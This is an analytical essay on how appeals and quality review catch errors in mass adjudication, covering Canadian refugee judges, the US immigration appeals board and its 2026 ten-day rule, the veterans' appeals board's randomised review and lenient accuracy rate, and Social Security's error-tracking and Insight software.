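An agency that judged its decision-making software by the reversal rate could be misled in the same way. If the software issues refusals so quickly, or explains them so poorly, that few people appeal (few do when US health insurers refuse care), the rate can stay low however many refusals are wrong. A new version could make more mistakes and still have a lower reversal rate because fewer people were able to appeal.

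### Reviewers who approve equally often but disagree

Reviewers also differ in whom they approve, so the outcome of an appeal can depend on who decides it. Their approval rates may not reveal these differences. Two judges who each approve half of the same group of claimants might approve exactly the same people or entirely different people.

In *Judicial Errors* (2017), Samuel Norris found a way to measure this in Canada, where refused refugee claimants could challenge the refusal only in the Federal Court. In the first of two stages, a judge decided whether the claimant had an arguable case. If not, the challenge ended there. If so, a judge at the second stage heard lawyers for both sides, without new evidence, and decided whether the challenge succeeded. The court assigned judges more or less at random at both stages.

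In Norris's model each case has a strength, *r*. Each judge has a threshold, *t*, and also misjudges each case by some amount, *e*, which may be positive or negative. In simplified form, the judge approves the case if

*r* > *t* + *e*

The threshold *t* measures severity, so a judge with a high *t* approves few people. The spread of *e* measures inconsistency. A perfectly consistent judge always has an *e* of zero and approves only the cases stronger than *t*, and all of them. Approval rates alone can't distinguish severity from inconsistency, because a judge who approves the strongest 15% of cases has the same rate as one who approves 15% at random.

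Second-stage results can help show which first-stage judges are better at recognising strong cases. Suppose two first-stage judges each let through 15 of 100 claimants. Random assignment gave them similar claimants, so if nine of one judge's 15 go on to win and only five of the other's do, the first judge was probably better at recognising strong cases. This works even if second-stage judges sometimes make mistakes, as long as they are more likely to approve a strong case than a weak one.

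Norris could also measure how consistent the second-stage judges were from how they responded to stronger cases. A strict first-stage judge passes on stronger cases, on average, than a lenient one. A careful second-stage judge should therefore approve a noticeably higher share of the strict judge's cases, while one who decided at random would approve the same share of both.

He estimated that two judges with the same approval rate disagree about 13% of claimants. Because judges approve so few people, this means an equally severe colleague would reject 58% of the average judge's approvals. Both figures hold if each judge would approve about 115 of 1,000 claimants. Both would approve about 49 of the same people, and each would approve another 66 whom the other would reject. If they chose the same number of people at random, each would reject nearly 90% of the other's choices, rather than 58%.

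These judges were also experienced specialists, and about 70% of their caseload was refugee cases. Norris found suggestive evidence that they disagreed mostly because they misjudged individual cases, and less because they had different ideologies or read the law differently. Judges became much more consistent in their first year and kept improving for at least ten years. During busy periods, judges in their first five years became less consistent, but more experienced judges did not. Norris also surveyed refugee lawyers, whose opinions of the judges matched his estimates fairly well. This is reassuring because his measure depends heavily on a model.

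This unreliability could be reduced. In 1988 Canada gave a committee of legal experts a veto over judicial appointments, and judges appointed afterwards were more consistent. Norris calculated that the court could also cut its refugee workload by about 18% just by changing which judges handled which stage, while still approving the same number of claimants with equally strong cases.

His results have different implications for a second look depending on how the institution arranges it. The Canadian claimant needed approval from two judges in a row. If a strong case has a 60% chance with each judge, and the judges' mistakes are independent, it has a 36% chance of getting both approvals. If one approval were enough, the chance would be 84%, but more weak cases would succeed as well.

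The first stage was meant to save the court's time by removing hopeless cases, but it also removed many good ones. Norris estimated that about 19% of the challenges would have succeeded if every claimant had had a full hearing, compared with about 6% under the existing system. That is roughly 11,400 successful cases between 1995 and 2012 instead of 3,700, so the first-stage judges turned away about two thirds of the claimants who would have won. Some of the extra wins would have been due to luck, because the second-stage judges were also inconsistent, so the 19% is not the share of original refusals that were wrong.

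A second, independent reviewer can therefore catch random errors, unless a hurried preliminary check dismisses the case first. Norris's measure cannot detect errors that all the judges share, because it treats judges as consistent whenever they agree about which cases are strong.

### Pressure on the Board

From 1999, a single member of the Board of Immigration Appeals could affirm some decisions without writing an opinion, and in 2002 Attorney General John Ashcroft made single-member decisions the norm. To affirm without opinion, the member must conclude that the immigration judge reached the correct result and that any errors were harmless or immaterial. The issues must also be either clearly settled by precedent or too insubstantial to need a written opinion. The judge's decision then becomes the government's final decision. Ashcroft and Kris Kobach, who had been his chief adviser on immigration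 law, later defended the changes as an answer to the backlog, which stood at 57,949 cases in February 2002.

Petitions to the federal appeals courts then surged. When the Board affirmed a decision without giving reasons, the immigrant could not tell whether anyone had considered her argument, and she could next turn to the courts. Some petitioners probably also wanted to delay their deportation. The courts upheld the shortened procedure unanimously in 13 reported cases, but they harshly criticised the quality of the immigration decisions now reaching them. The reform had moved part of the reviewing work from the Board to the courts.

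After that criticism, Attorney General Alberto Gonzales ordered a review in 2006 and introduced performance evaluations for Board members that consider whether they decide appeals on time. Scholars objected that this rewarded members for affirming. At Social Security, judges complained that output targets pushed them towards approving claims, because a refusal takes longer to write. Board members, by contrast, can affirm a deportation order without writing anything. Pressure for speed seems to favour whichever result needs the least explanation, so it may help claimants at Social Security and hurt them at the Board.

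In a 2025 brief to the Supreme Court in *Urias Orellana v. Bondi*, immigration law professors argued that most decisions by the Board of Immigration Appeals still came from one member, often with no written opinion, and that the Board published too few precedents to keep immigration judges consistent. The professors were arguing for closer review by the courts, so they had reason to stress the Board's faults.

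The number of reviewers has also fallen. The Justice Department expanded the Board to 28 members in 2024 (Immigration Courtside, *BIA EXPANDS TO 28 APPELLATE JUDGES!*, 2024). A year later it cut the number to 15 through an interim rule, on which the Center for Gender & Refugee Studies filed a formal comment, *Reducing the Size of the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2025). The Board had 202,946 pending appeals at the end of September 2025, or about 13,500 for each seat. A member who decided ten every working day would need more than five years to clear that share, even with no new appeals.

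### Dismissal as the default

In February 2026 the Justice Department issued a rule under which the Board would dismiss nearly every appeal without deciding whether the immigration judge had been right. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, a single member would dismiss the appeal "without further consideration" unless that member referred it to the full Board. A majority of the permanent members, eight if all 15 seats were full, would then have to vote to accept the appeal within ten days of its filing, or it would fail automatically.

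The rule also cut the time to appeal from 30 days to ten in most cases and treated any argument missing from the first form as abandoned. Asylum seekers would keep the 30 days if the judge had rejected their claim on its merits, but would have ten if the judge had barred it because they applied too late, had already lost an earlier claim, or could be sent to another country under an agreement.

The Justice Department cited the backlog, which had grown more than fivefold from 37,285 appeals in fiscal year 2015. It wanted the Board to concentrate on new or complex legal questions and not get "bogged down" in ordinary ones. It also argued that people no longer needed 30 days because they could now file electronically from anywhere at any hour. The department has a point about the backlog, since people with good claims may wait years for an answer and the delay can let people with bad claims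 stay. The cut to 15 seats probably didn't help, but it came too late to explain most of the ten-year rise. The argument about electronic filing is weaker, because filing online only saves time delivering the form, and Hausman's research suggests that immigrants mainly need time to find someone who can fill it in.

The department also said that the Board might already have affirmed many of the affected appeals without opinion. But a member must determine that the result was correct before affirming without opinion, while the new rule lets the Board dismiss an appeal without anyone determining that.

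On 8 March 2026, the day before the rule was due to take effect, the court struck down the rule's central parts because the department had not first given the public a chance to comment. The court left some smaller changes in place, such as a requirement that both sides file their written arguments at the same time. It did not decide whether the restrictions themselves were lawful, so the department could propose them again.

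The department issued its final rule on 17 November. The rule responds to the public comments and adopts the February version with minor changes, according to the official summary in NoticeWatch's *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (2026). As of early December, it was due to take effect on 17 December 2026. The ten-day limit will apply to rulings from that date, *US Cuts Immigrant Appeal Window to 10 Days* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports. The department received 1,615 comments, according to Valdez's *United States to Reinstate Immigration Appeal Restrictions on December 17* (2026), and it maintains that members can still examine the file before they dismiss an appeal. Members can do so, but they have ten days to do it and a very large number of other files to handle.

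Six days after the department published the rule, its own Board made the deadline stricter by ending an exception that had let it accept late appeals in extraordinary circumstances, as Navarro (2026) reports in *U.S. Revokes Key Protection for Immigration Appeals, Shortens Deadline to 10 Days*. An immigrant who misses the deadline may also lose the chance to go to federal court, because federal courts can review a deportation order only if she has used the appeals available to her as of right. Immigrants' organisations have opposed the rule, and so has a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, which said that the rule denies people a fair hearing, according to EconoTimes' *US Cuts Deportation Appeal Deadline to 10 Days, Raising Fairness Concerns* (2026).

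If Hausman is right about why people do not appeal, the rule will further skew which cases reach the Board. An immigrant who loses without a lawyer currently has 30 days to find one. With only ten days, a larger share of those who appeal will be people who already had a lawyer at the hearing, and these people disproportionately appeared before patient judges.

The rule may also make the Board worse at noticing systematic errors. Under it, members are supposed to look for novel questions, and an error that immigration judges repeat in thousands of cases soon stops looking novel. The fiftieth appeal about the same outdated country report will look like the ordinary cases the department wants the Board to spend less time on. A member who remembers the other 49 could still refer it. But the older rules listed a recurring issue of law or fact as a reason to give a case to three members, while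 the department stresses novelty in its argument for the new rule.

Immigrants whose appeals the Board dismisses can still go to a federal court if they file in time, and after 2002 many did. The court would then review the immigration judge's reasoning directly, with no Board opinion to refine or correct it. Filing in federal court does not automatically stop a deportation, as Valdez notes, so some people may be deported before the court rules.

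### What the recent figures can show

The asylum denial rate reached 94% in June 2026, which leaves little room for the kind of gap found between the two Miami judges. If the other 6% of applicants won, at most about one case in eight can have gone to a judge who grants asylum half the time or more. Judges may well differ less than they used to, but that isn't evidence that their decisions are more accurate. The denial rate alone also doesn't show how many refusals were wrong, because the mix of applicants and the law both change over time.

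NPR, the US public radio network, counted the Board's published decisions for 2025 and found that 97% favored the government. The Board decides most cases in unpublished orders and publishes a small number that it wants immigration judges to follow, so this figure can't be taken as the government's success rate in all appeals. A Board that wanted to tighten the law would naturally publish cases the government won, even if immigrants were winning a fair number of the unpublished ones. The count also combines appeals that immigrants lost with appeals that the government brought and won, so it doesn't give a reversal rate even for the published cases.

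The Board's published decisions also bind immigration judges across the country, which makes them its main form of feedback. A good precedent can correct a mistake in thousands of later cases, including those of people who would never have appealed. A mistaken precedent can affect just as many, and decisions that follow it will look correct to the Board on review.

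## Veterans' appeals: a randomised test of an added layer of review

Hausman wanted reviewers to pick immigration cases at random instead of waiting for people to appeal. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, part of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), had been doing something similar since 1998, drawing random samples of its own draft decisions for expert lawyers to check. Because the samples were random, researchers could later test whether the extra check improved the decisions, and they found no appreciable difference.

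### How the checks worked

A veteran who believes military service damaged her knee applies to one of the VA's regional offices. If the office refuses, or rates the disability too low, she can appeal to the Board, where a staff lawyer drafts a decision and a judge signs it. If she loses again, she can go to the US Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, an independent court that takes no new evidence. The court can reverse the decision but far more often remands it, sending the case back to the Board. The Board had about 90 judges and a backlog of more than 425,000 cases, and historically decided about 50,000 a year, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019).

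The quality review came between the draft and the final decision. As Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues explain in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (2019), the Board randomly selected 5% to 10% of drafts for a team of full-time staff lawyers. If the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memorandum so the judge could correct the draft. The programme's stated goals were to measure the Board's accuracy and to reduce remands by the court.

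Few systems give human reviewers better conditions. These were specialists who did nothing else, and they saw the decision before it could harm anyone.

### What the lottery showed

Because the Board chose drafts for checking by lottery, any later difference between the checked and unchecked drafts, beyond what chance would produce, must come from the review. If the Board had picked the hardest cases instead, the checked decisions would probably have led to more appeals however good the reviewers were. Random assignment solves the same problem when researchers compare judges.

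Ho worked with Cassandra Handan-Nader, David Marcus and David Ames, who had run the Board's quality review office. They obtained data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016 and compared how often veterans appealed to the court and how often the court sent the decision back. They describe their estimates as precise and report "no appreciable effects" on either outcome.

A study of this size can be precise. The checked cases numbered roughly 30,000, or 5% of 600,000. GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) estimates that veterans took about 10% of the Board's decisions to court in 1999 and 2000. At that rate, chance alone would move the appeal rate among the checked cases by no more than about a third of a percentage point, 19 times out of 20, so a fall from 10% to 9% would have been easy to detect.

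A draft that the reviewers judged free of error was about as likely to end in an appeal as one that nobody had checked, Ho and Marcus write in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, published by SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford.

The sampling may not always have been perfect. In 2002 GAO found that the Board was not ensuring that the sample included decisions from the end of the fiscal year. If judges rushed those decisions to meet their annual targets, leaving them out would have made the checked group look better than the rest, so this flaw is unlikely to have hidden a benefit from the added review.

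### A forgiving way to count errors

The Board also published an accuracy rate, calculated as the share of sampled drafts in which the reviewers had found no error. For over a decade the rate was between 91% and 95%, and the Board cited it to Congress and the public.

The Board's accuracy rate had once been lower. In 2001 it was 87%, against a goal of 90%. At that time, reviewers failed a draft for a mistake in any of six areas, including format, which covered grammar and spelling. GAO argued that the Board was understating its accuracy, because the court would not send a decision back over a spelling mistake. Without the format errors, the 2001 rate would have been 92%. The objection was sensible, but excluding those errors would raise the rate by five points without improving any decisions. In the same report, GAO noted that in 1999 and 2000 the court had reversed or remanded, at least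 in part, about 67% of the appealed decisions it ruled on.

The accuracy rate also stayed suspiciously high as the caseload grew. The Board decided 52,661 cases in 2017 and 85,288 in 2018, an increase of 62%, and reported 94% accuracy for 2018. A judge was deciding 25 to 30 cases a week, each typically with thousands of pages of exhibits. SIEPR reports that one judge told the researchers the rush had forced him to approve work he would once have rejected. "I could have integrity here or I could stay employed," he said. It is more likely that the rate was not very sensitive to mistakes than that the judges as a group had become much faster without making more of them.

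The best evidence for this comes from decisions that both the reviewers and the court examined. According to SIEPR, the reviewers found defective reasoning in these decisions one-sixth as often as the court did. The court sent back nearly three quarters of the decisions that the reviewers had passed as error-free and veterans then appealed.

That last figure applies only to appealed cases, so it doesn't mean that three quarters of all the approved drafts were faulty. Suppose the reviewers check 1,000 drafts, find errors in 60 and pass the other 940. If veterans appeal 10% of those 940, the court sees 94 and sends back about 70. No court examines the remaining 846. If every remand counts as an error, the Board's true accuracy was about 87% if all 846 were sound, and only about 24% if three quarters of them were faulty too. The Board would have reported 94%. The 24% figure is surely far too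 low, because veterans and their lawyers tend to appeal decisions with visible flaws, and many of the other decisions gave veterans what they wanted. The remand rate is therefore evidence that the reviewers missed a lot, but we can't tell from it what share of all the decisions were wrong.

Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme's failure was "likely by design". Recording an error might help one veteran, but it also lowered the score that the Board reported to Congress, and such scores affect an agency's funding. The Board therefore had a reason to count errors leniently. The VA's general counsel questioned the score in 2010 because the court was sending back so many decisions. In 2017, about 100 of the Board's staff lawyers sent congressional committees a statement saying they had lost confidence in its management.

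The lottery shows that the review had no appreciable effect, but it does not establish a motive. That explanation rests on the documents and interviews. There is also a more innocent reason for leniency. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) reports that, according to Board officials, reviewers had to respect the judges' discretion and so looked only for errors that were "undebatable". A majority of the review lawyers, together with their chief, had to agree on an error before anyone could write to the judge. Someone who cared only about judicial independence might have designed the same rule. But the rule still produced a flattering number, and the Board had little reason to look for a stricter one.

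Companies and agencies that use AI could easily misread their own correction rates in the same way. If staff change 6% of a program's decisions, the program may be right 94% of the time, or the staff may object only to blatant mistakes. To find out which, they need an independent check of the same decisions.

### Was the court simply stricter?

Board officials think the court's remands are a poor measure of the quality of their judges' work. Kenneth Arnold, the Board's vice chairman, argued this at a congressional hearing in November 2023 (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, *Examining the VA Appeals Process*, 2024). He said that veterans did not appeal 92% of the Board's decisions, and that 78% of the appeals they did file came back without a judge of the court seeing them. In those cases the VA's lawyers and the veteran's lawyer agree to a remand. Arnold said this was usually so that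 the Board could explain a refusal more fully. He compared these agreements to legal settlements, and said they helped to generate $45 million to $50 million a year in lawyers' fees while relatively few veterans ended up with higher payments.

The 92% figure is weak evidence of quality. By Arnold's own account, the Board grants at least some relief in about a third of its decisions and sends many other claims back to the regional offices for more work. So a large share of the veterans who did not appeal had not received a final refusal.

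His point about remands is stronger, since a better explanation may leave the result unchanged. But the Board's record looks better or worse depending on which remands are counted. In its annual report for fiscal year 2022, the Board said that the court's judges had upheld at least 95% of its decisions. At the hearing, the subcommittee's chairman said that, according to the court, only 5% of the appealed refusals had been legally correct. The Board had compared affirmed decisions only with outright reversals and left out every remand. Zachary Stolz, a partner in a law firm that represents veterans, included the remands that judges had ordered and found that the judges had affirmed 411 decisions and at least partly set aside about 1,120, so the Board won about 27% of the time. The chairman's 5% presumably also includes the thousands of remands that the lawyers agreed between themselves.

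Stolz's firm earns fees from such appeals, and a busy government lawyer may agree to a remand because it is less work than defending the decision. The agreed remands therefore probably overstate the Board's errors somewhat. But court officials told GAO that in such an agreement the VA generally acknowledges that it made a factual or legal error, or that the case needs more information. The 27% is harder to discount. If the lawyers settled the cases with the plainest errors, the judges decided the ones that the VA thought it could defend, and the VA still lost most of them.

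Even if the court was too strict, that would not excuse the quality review, because one of the review's stated goals was to reduce remands by this court. Reviewers who knew what the court wanted could have told judges to write fuller explanations, even if they disagreed with the court. By 2023, however, Board officials were telling GAO that reducing remands was not their goal.

The reviewers and the court also seem to have found different faults. Inadequate explanation accounted for about three quarters of the court's reasons for sending cases back in the years GAO examined. In appeals under the newer procedures Congress created in 2017, inadequate explanation was not among the four errors the Board's reviewers found most often. Their most common finding, 31% of the total, was that a judge had unnecessarily sent a claim back to a regional office.

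### Could the reviewers have been good at their job?

The reviewers might have given good advice in too few cases to affect the averages. Suppose they flagged 7% of drafts, judges fixed every one, and each fix prevented any remand that would have followed. If the flagged drafts were no more likely than others to end in a remand, the programme would have prevented about one remand in 14. With veterans appealing 10% of decisions and the court returning three quarters of those, remands would have fallen from 7.5% of all decisions to about 7%. A study of this size would probably detect that, but it could easily miss an effect half as large. The null result is therefore strong evidence against the programme as a whole but much weaker evidence against the individual memoranda. This possibility is compatible with Ho and colleagues' explanation, because counting errors leniently is one possible reason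 the reviewers wrote so few memoranda.

Judges may also have ignored some of the memoranda. GAO found in 2023 that judges could follow the recommended correction, ask for reconsideration or do nothing. The Board did not track which they chose, so nobody could know how many of the errors that reviewers had caught still reached veterans. Officials were unsure whether tracking would be useful, given that judges have the final say.

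Comparing checked and unchecked drafts also misses whatever judges learned from the reviews and applied to other cases. Suppose a judge received a memorandum about one knee claim and then handled the next 20 correctly. Most of those 20 would be in the unchecked group, so both groups would improve and the gap between them would stay small. The Board did try to teach its staff, and by the 2023 audit it was sending all its judges and lawyers a monthly digest of errors and running training on common ones. But if they had learned much, the court should gradually have found less to correct, and between 2019 and 2022 it sent back over 80% of appealed decisions, at least in part. There is no sign of a large improvement, though changes in the mix of appeals or in how readily lawyers settle could have hidden some.

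The reviewers may have lacked information, too. By the time a case reaches the court, a lawyer for the veteran has often searched the file for mistakes and written a brief about them. The Board's reviewers worked from checklists, and nobody argued the veteran's side to them. Even a conscientious expert will miss things in thousands of pages if no one points out the page that matters. This is a reason to doubt that stricter instructions alone would have closed the gap with the court, although the study did not test how much the lack of information contributed.

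### A different kind of review

Ames had become suspicious of the programme while running it. He told Stanford News that the Board was using some of its best lawyers to produce "an essentially arbitrary number" when they could have been working to reduce errors. As head of the office, he designed a pilot of another approach, and he and the same three colleagues based their proposals for reform on it. They argue that neither court rulings nor internal management alone can fix mass adjudication, and they propose combining outside intervention, oversight by people with a stake in the decisions, and better management within the agency.

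The case for outside oversight is convincing, because the problem was not visible in the figures the Board itself gave Congress. But the lottery tested only the old programme, so a separate test would be needed to show whether a replacement would do better.

Outsiders can run such tests only if agencies let them see the data. According to The Regulatory Review, the Administrative Conference advised agencies in 2021 to disclose how they design and run their quality reviews, and to consider releasing case data without names so that outside researchers can check the results. At the Board, the first rigorous outside test came about two decades after the first reviews.

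### What the auditors found, and what the Board changed

GAO's 2023 audit found that the Board could not always support its reported accuracy rate. The Board had no written procedure for calculating the rate. One official calculated it, and nobody checked the result. The Board had lost the original error data for two of the four years that GAO examined. It also supplied two sets of error counts for fiscal years 2020 and 2021 that did not match, and officials could not explain why.

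The sample was large enough to estimate the accuracy rate closely. In fiscal year 2022, reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts under the newer procedures, an accuracy rate of 91.9%. The Board calculated a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points for a full year's sample. A larger sample would only have given a more exact estimate of how often reviewers found an undebatable error.

The Board had also not analysed why the same errors kept recurring or why the court kept sending cases back. Most of the judges and lawyers in GAO's discussion groups found the memoranda and training generally helpful, but some said they got more from an unofficial blog where colleagues wrote about new court rulings.

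Later updates to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) describe several changes the Board has since made. In December 2024 it adopted a written procedure under which an official in the budget office certifies the figures. It now calls the result a "quality assurance rate" instead of an accuracy rate, which is less misleading. Judges have ten days to answer a memorandum by saying whether they will make the correction. The Board also sends judges monthly reports on the decisions that the court has returned. Officials say that returned cases now go automatically to the judge who signed the original decision. At Social Security, returned cases in the inspector general's sample went back to the original judge only about half the time.

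Board officials report that judges agree to make most of the corrections. This shows that the memoranda now have some effect, but not that the reviewers have started to notice the faults that the court finds. Judges have little reason to resist when reviewers raise only errors that nobody could dispute. The monthly reports look more promising, because each judge learns from them what someone outside the Board thought was wrong.

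By July 2025 GAO had closed two of its four recommendations. In one of the two still open, GAO asked for a plan to investigate the causes of common errors and remands, and the Board had hired a consultant to help write it. In the other, GAO asked the Board to study whether its judges decide similar cases consistently. Officials rejected this recommendation, saying it would be wrong to force independent judges to agree. GAO replied that it wanted the Board to find shared misunderstandings of the law, not dictate results, and that Social Security already used its own decision data to look for repeated errors.

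## Social Security's use of decision data to find repeated errors

The Social Security data that GAO pointed to come from the most promising attempt to use review for more than correcting individual cases. From 2008, staff at the SSA's Appeals Council recorded, in a form a computer could count, why they sent decisions back. They looked for patterns and told judges and policy staff what they found. Over the following years, the judges' allowance rates moved somewhat closer together, but it is less clear how much of this the Council caused, or whether more claimants got the right decision.

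Gerald Ray, a Council judge and senior manager, led much of the work and co-wrote most of the published accounts of it. Ray and Lubbers (2015), in *A Government Success Story*, write that the most common reasons for sending cases back had hardly changed over the years. Council members knew these reasons from experience, but without figures they could not get policies changed. The SSA also reported an accuracy rate based on small random samples of decisions. Ray and Sklar (2019), in *An Operational Approach to Eliminating Backlogs in the Social Security Disability Program*, recall that this rate was always high and barely moved, even when the agency's leaders, policies, training and staff changed. They therefore doubted it, and the veterans' Board might have doubted its own steady figure for the same reason.

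### Recording why decisions fail

Ray and his colleagues drew the agency's disability rules as a decision tree showing the steps a judge should follow to reach each of about 2,000 possible outcomes. They turned the steps into questions and built them into the Appeals Council Analysis Tool, which the Council began using in March 2008. By 2015 the tool had more than 500 questions, though a paralegal or lawyer reviewing a decision answered only those that applied. In the warehouse worker's case, a reviewer might have to record whether the judge explained why one doctor's report outweighed three others. Reviewers had previously described such problems in their own words, which made the problems hard to count.

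The Council added the courts' reasons for remands to its data in 2009 and the results of its checks on approvals in 2011. A new Division of Quality carried out those checks, with about 60 analysts from the Council's existing staff. In its first four years, the division randomly sampled about 3,700 to 7,100 cases a year, mostly approvals. By 2015 it had not yet begun random checks on unappealed refusals, so it was still unlikely to notice a disabled person who had lost and given up.

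One project did reach people like that. The Council's analysts found that hearing offices were dismissing some valid claims on procedural grounds, and Ray and Sklar write that most of these claimants were too impaired to meet the demands of the hearing process. Staff built a statistical model to find these dismissals so that the SSA could award the benefits. Ordinary appeals would probably not have corrected most of them, since someone too ill to cope with the hearing process is also likely to miss the deadline to appeal.

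### From a pattern to a correction

The analysts displayed their results as heat maps, grids with a row for each type of error and a column for each hearing office or court, shaded darker where the error was more common. If only one office has a dark square, its judges may need training, but if the whole row is dark, nearly everyone is struggling with the same policy, which is probably unclear. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho, Ray and colleagues, 2022) reports that Council staff proposed clearer wording in such cases and made hundreds of changes to the manual for hearings and appeals.

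Individual judges got their results through an internal website called How MI Doing (MI stands for "management information"). Managers had previously told judges each month how many cases they had decided, but not how good the decisions were. The website showed each judge their agreement rate with the Council, leaving out remands for reasons beyond the judge's control. Judges could compare themselves with colleagues locally and nationally. If the Council kept sending back a judge's decisions for the same reason, the website offered training on the relevant rule, starting with a short desk guide.

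The Council looked more closely at outliers, usually judges at least two standard deviations from the average on some measure. In these focused reviews, a team of lawyers sampled 60 or more cases, read a smaller number in depth and agreed on its findings. Executives then arranged for a senior judge to discuss the findings with the judge concerned. The reviews were meant to improve later decisions, so the Council did not change the decisions it reviewed, even if it found them wrong. Its managers concluded that few errors involved fraud. They thought most came from judges taking shortcuts, skipping steps that usually made no difference but did in those cases.

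Individual appeals usually lack this kind of feedback. But because the decision tree came from the agency's own policies, the Council could tell whether a judge had departed from a policy more easily than whether the policy was right. For example, judges often have to decide which jobs a claimant could still do. Ray and Sklar wrote in 2019 that one of the agency's main sources for this was a dictionary of occupations that had last been updated in 1991, and only slightly. A judge could follow every step correctly and still refuse a claim because of a job that no longer matched its description. In 2013, Ray had proposed updating the information, but the agency showed little interest.

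### Insight and other software

With Insight, software checks people's decisions rather than the reverse. It analyzes the text of a hearing decision together with the SSA's existing data on the claimant, and flags about 30 kinds of possible defect, mainly contradictions and departures from policy. For instance, if a decision cites a rule for older claimants, Insight can check it against the claimant's date of birth. Staff who write up judges' decisions run Insight on their drafts so that they or the judge can fix problems before the decision goes out. Appeals Council analysts run it on issued decisions before recommending what the Council should do. Insight does not recommend an outcome, and staff decide whether a flag matters.

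Because Insight does not search the claimant's medical file, it would miss a judge's misreading of the warehouse worker's scan. It might flag a decision that found her unable to stand for long and then named a standing job she could do. A writer could also clear some flags by adding a missing sentence, which would make the decision easier to defend without making it more likely to be right.

The Council gave all its analysts access to Insight in August 2017 and then studied about 50,000 cases over five months. Analysts who used Insight recorded an average of 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 for those who did not, and took 4.7 fewer days. The Council's adjudicators returned 12.6% of users' cases for more work, compared with 21.5% of non-users' cases (SSA Office of the Inspector General, *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies*, 2019).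 These results are encouraging, but analysts chose whether to use Insight, and more careful analysts may have been more likely to use it. Insight also could not handle partial approvals or dismissals at the time, so the two groups may have had different kinds of cases.

The Council studied two of the flags more closely and found that each was correct more than 86% of the time, so up to one in seven of their alerts could be false. The figure doesn't measure the errors Insight missed. One user told the auditors that Insight had flagged no problems in a decision where the user had spotted several legal errors.

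There is less evidence from the hearing offices. By September 2018 the SSA had given Insight to all its decision writers and required them to use it for full approvals. But it had not tracked whether those decisions were sent back less often, so the SSA Office of the Inspector General could not tell whether Insight had improved them. The auditors also found that the SSA's policy office had never checked whether the flags matched SSA policies. If a flag was based on a misreading of policy, Insight would prompt writers across the country to make the same mistake. The agency agreed to have the policy office review the flags.

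Another experiment, case clustering, changed only the order in which employees handled cases. A program used data from the Analysis Tool and hearing offices to group similar pending cases. The same employees who would have handled them anyway worked through one group at a time, so they did not have to look up the same rules for every case. Ray and Sklar report that this cut processing time by nearly 12% and improved quality by 7.5%, but they do not describe a control group. Clustering could also help people notice systematic errors, because a reviewer who sees the same odd reasoning in several cases in a short time is more likely to suspect a common cause. The Council used clustering only for a limited time.

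The Council's staff also built a model to estimate which claimants waiting for hearings were likely to win, so that managers could move those cases forward. They deliberately did not show the estimates to the people deciding the cases, which was a simple protection against automation bias. This was probably wise, because Glaze and colleagues report that the model marked about 10% of cases as likely approvals, when only 2.5% to 3% typically ended in full approval.

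### Fewer remands, until 2014

Ray and Lubbers give these figures for fiscal years 2010 to 2014:

| Measure | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council remands, as a share of all cases it completed | 21.8% | 21.2% | 18.6% | 17.1% | 14.3% |
| New court cases, as a share of Council decisions that claimants could take to court | 16.2% | 15.1% | 13.0% | 13.7% | 14.0% |
| Court remands, as a share of new court cases | 49.5% | 43.7% | 40.4% | 37.2% | 47.4% |

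The Council's own remands fell by a third, and its agreement rate with judges rose from the mid-70s in 2012 to nearly 90% in 2015. Both changes are what one would expect if the training worked, but the Council both trained the judges and reviewed their decisions. Judges may have learned to write decisions that the Council would pass, or the Council may have become easier to satisfy.

The Council was also working faster, completing 94 cases per staff member in 2009, 146 in 2013 and 161 in 2017. Better data may have helped, but managers had also introduced individual output standards and new training that made recruits fully productive in five months instead of 18. One Council member can deny a request for review, but granting one takes two or three members. Pressure for speed could therefore have lowered the remand rate even if the judges' decisions had not improved.

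The court figures are a better test because the courts did not design the training. Multiplying the last two rows gives the number of court remands for every 100 Council decisions that claimants could take to court. This number fell from 8.0 in 2010 to 5.1 in 2013, then rose to 6.7 in 2014. The 2014 figure is still about a sixth lower than the 2010 figure, but the improvement is much less clear than in the Council's own figures. Some of the rise may be due to timing, since courts often decide cases filed in an earlier year. The Council's heat maps also showed that courts differed widely in their reasons for sending cases back, so the courts did not apply a uniform standard either.

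### Why judges moved closer together

GAO estimated that the gap between strict and generous judges narrowed by 5 percentage points between fiscal years 2007 and 2015, after allowing for differences between their cases. It had put the gap for a typical claim at as much as 46 points, so most of the disagreement remained. SSA officials attributed the change to better quality checks and training. Insight cannot have contributed, because the Council did not start testing it until 2017.

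The number of judges who allowed more than 70% of claims fell by two thirds between 2010 and 2023, according to the 2025 report by the SSA Office of the Inspector General. But judges can fall below 70% without their allowance rates getting closer together. If those rates form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the average falls from 67% to 57%, the share of judges above 70% falls from about 42% to 19% with no change in the spread. A falling average probably explains part of the change, because Ray and Lubbers note that judges were refusing a growing share of claims. The full range of allowance rates also hardly narrowed, going from 9% to 100% in 2010 to 6% to 95% in 2023.

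Some of the judges with the most extreme rates also left. The inspector general's staff had identified the 24 judges with the highest and lowest rates in 2010. By 2016, most were no longer at the extremes, because their rates had changed or they were no longer judges. If a judge's rate became less extreme after a focused review, that is some evidence that the programme worked, but a judge's retirement is not.

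Publicity may also have made generous judges more cautious, independently of the heat map. The Huntington scandal broke in 2011, and that year a law professor proposed abolishing the judges' stage of the process. The Cato Institute's *What We Should Do about Social Security Disability* responds to that proposal. After the audit of 44 fast and generous judges, *SSA Investigation of Judges Shows $2 Billion in Questionable DI Payments* (Greszler, 2014) put the waste at $45 million per judge.

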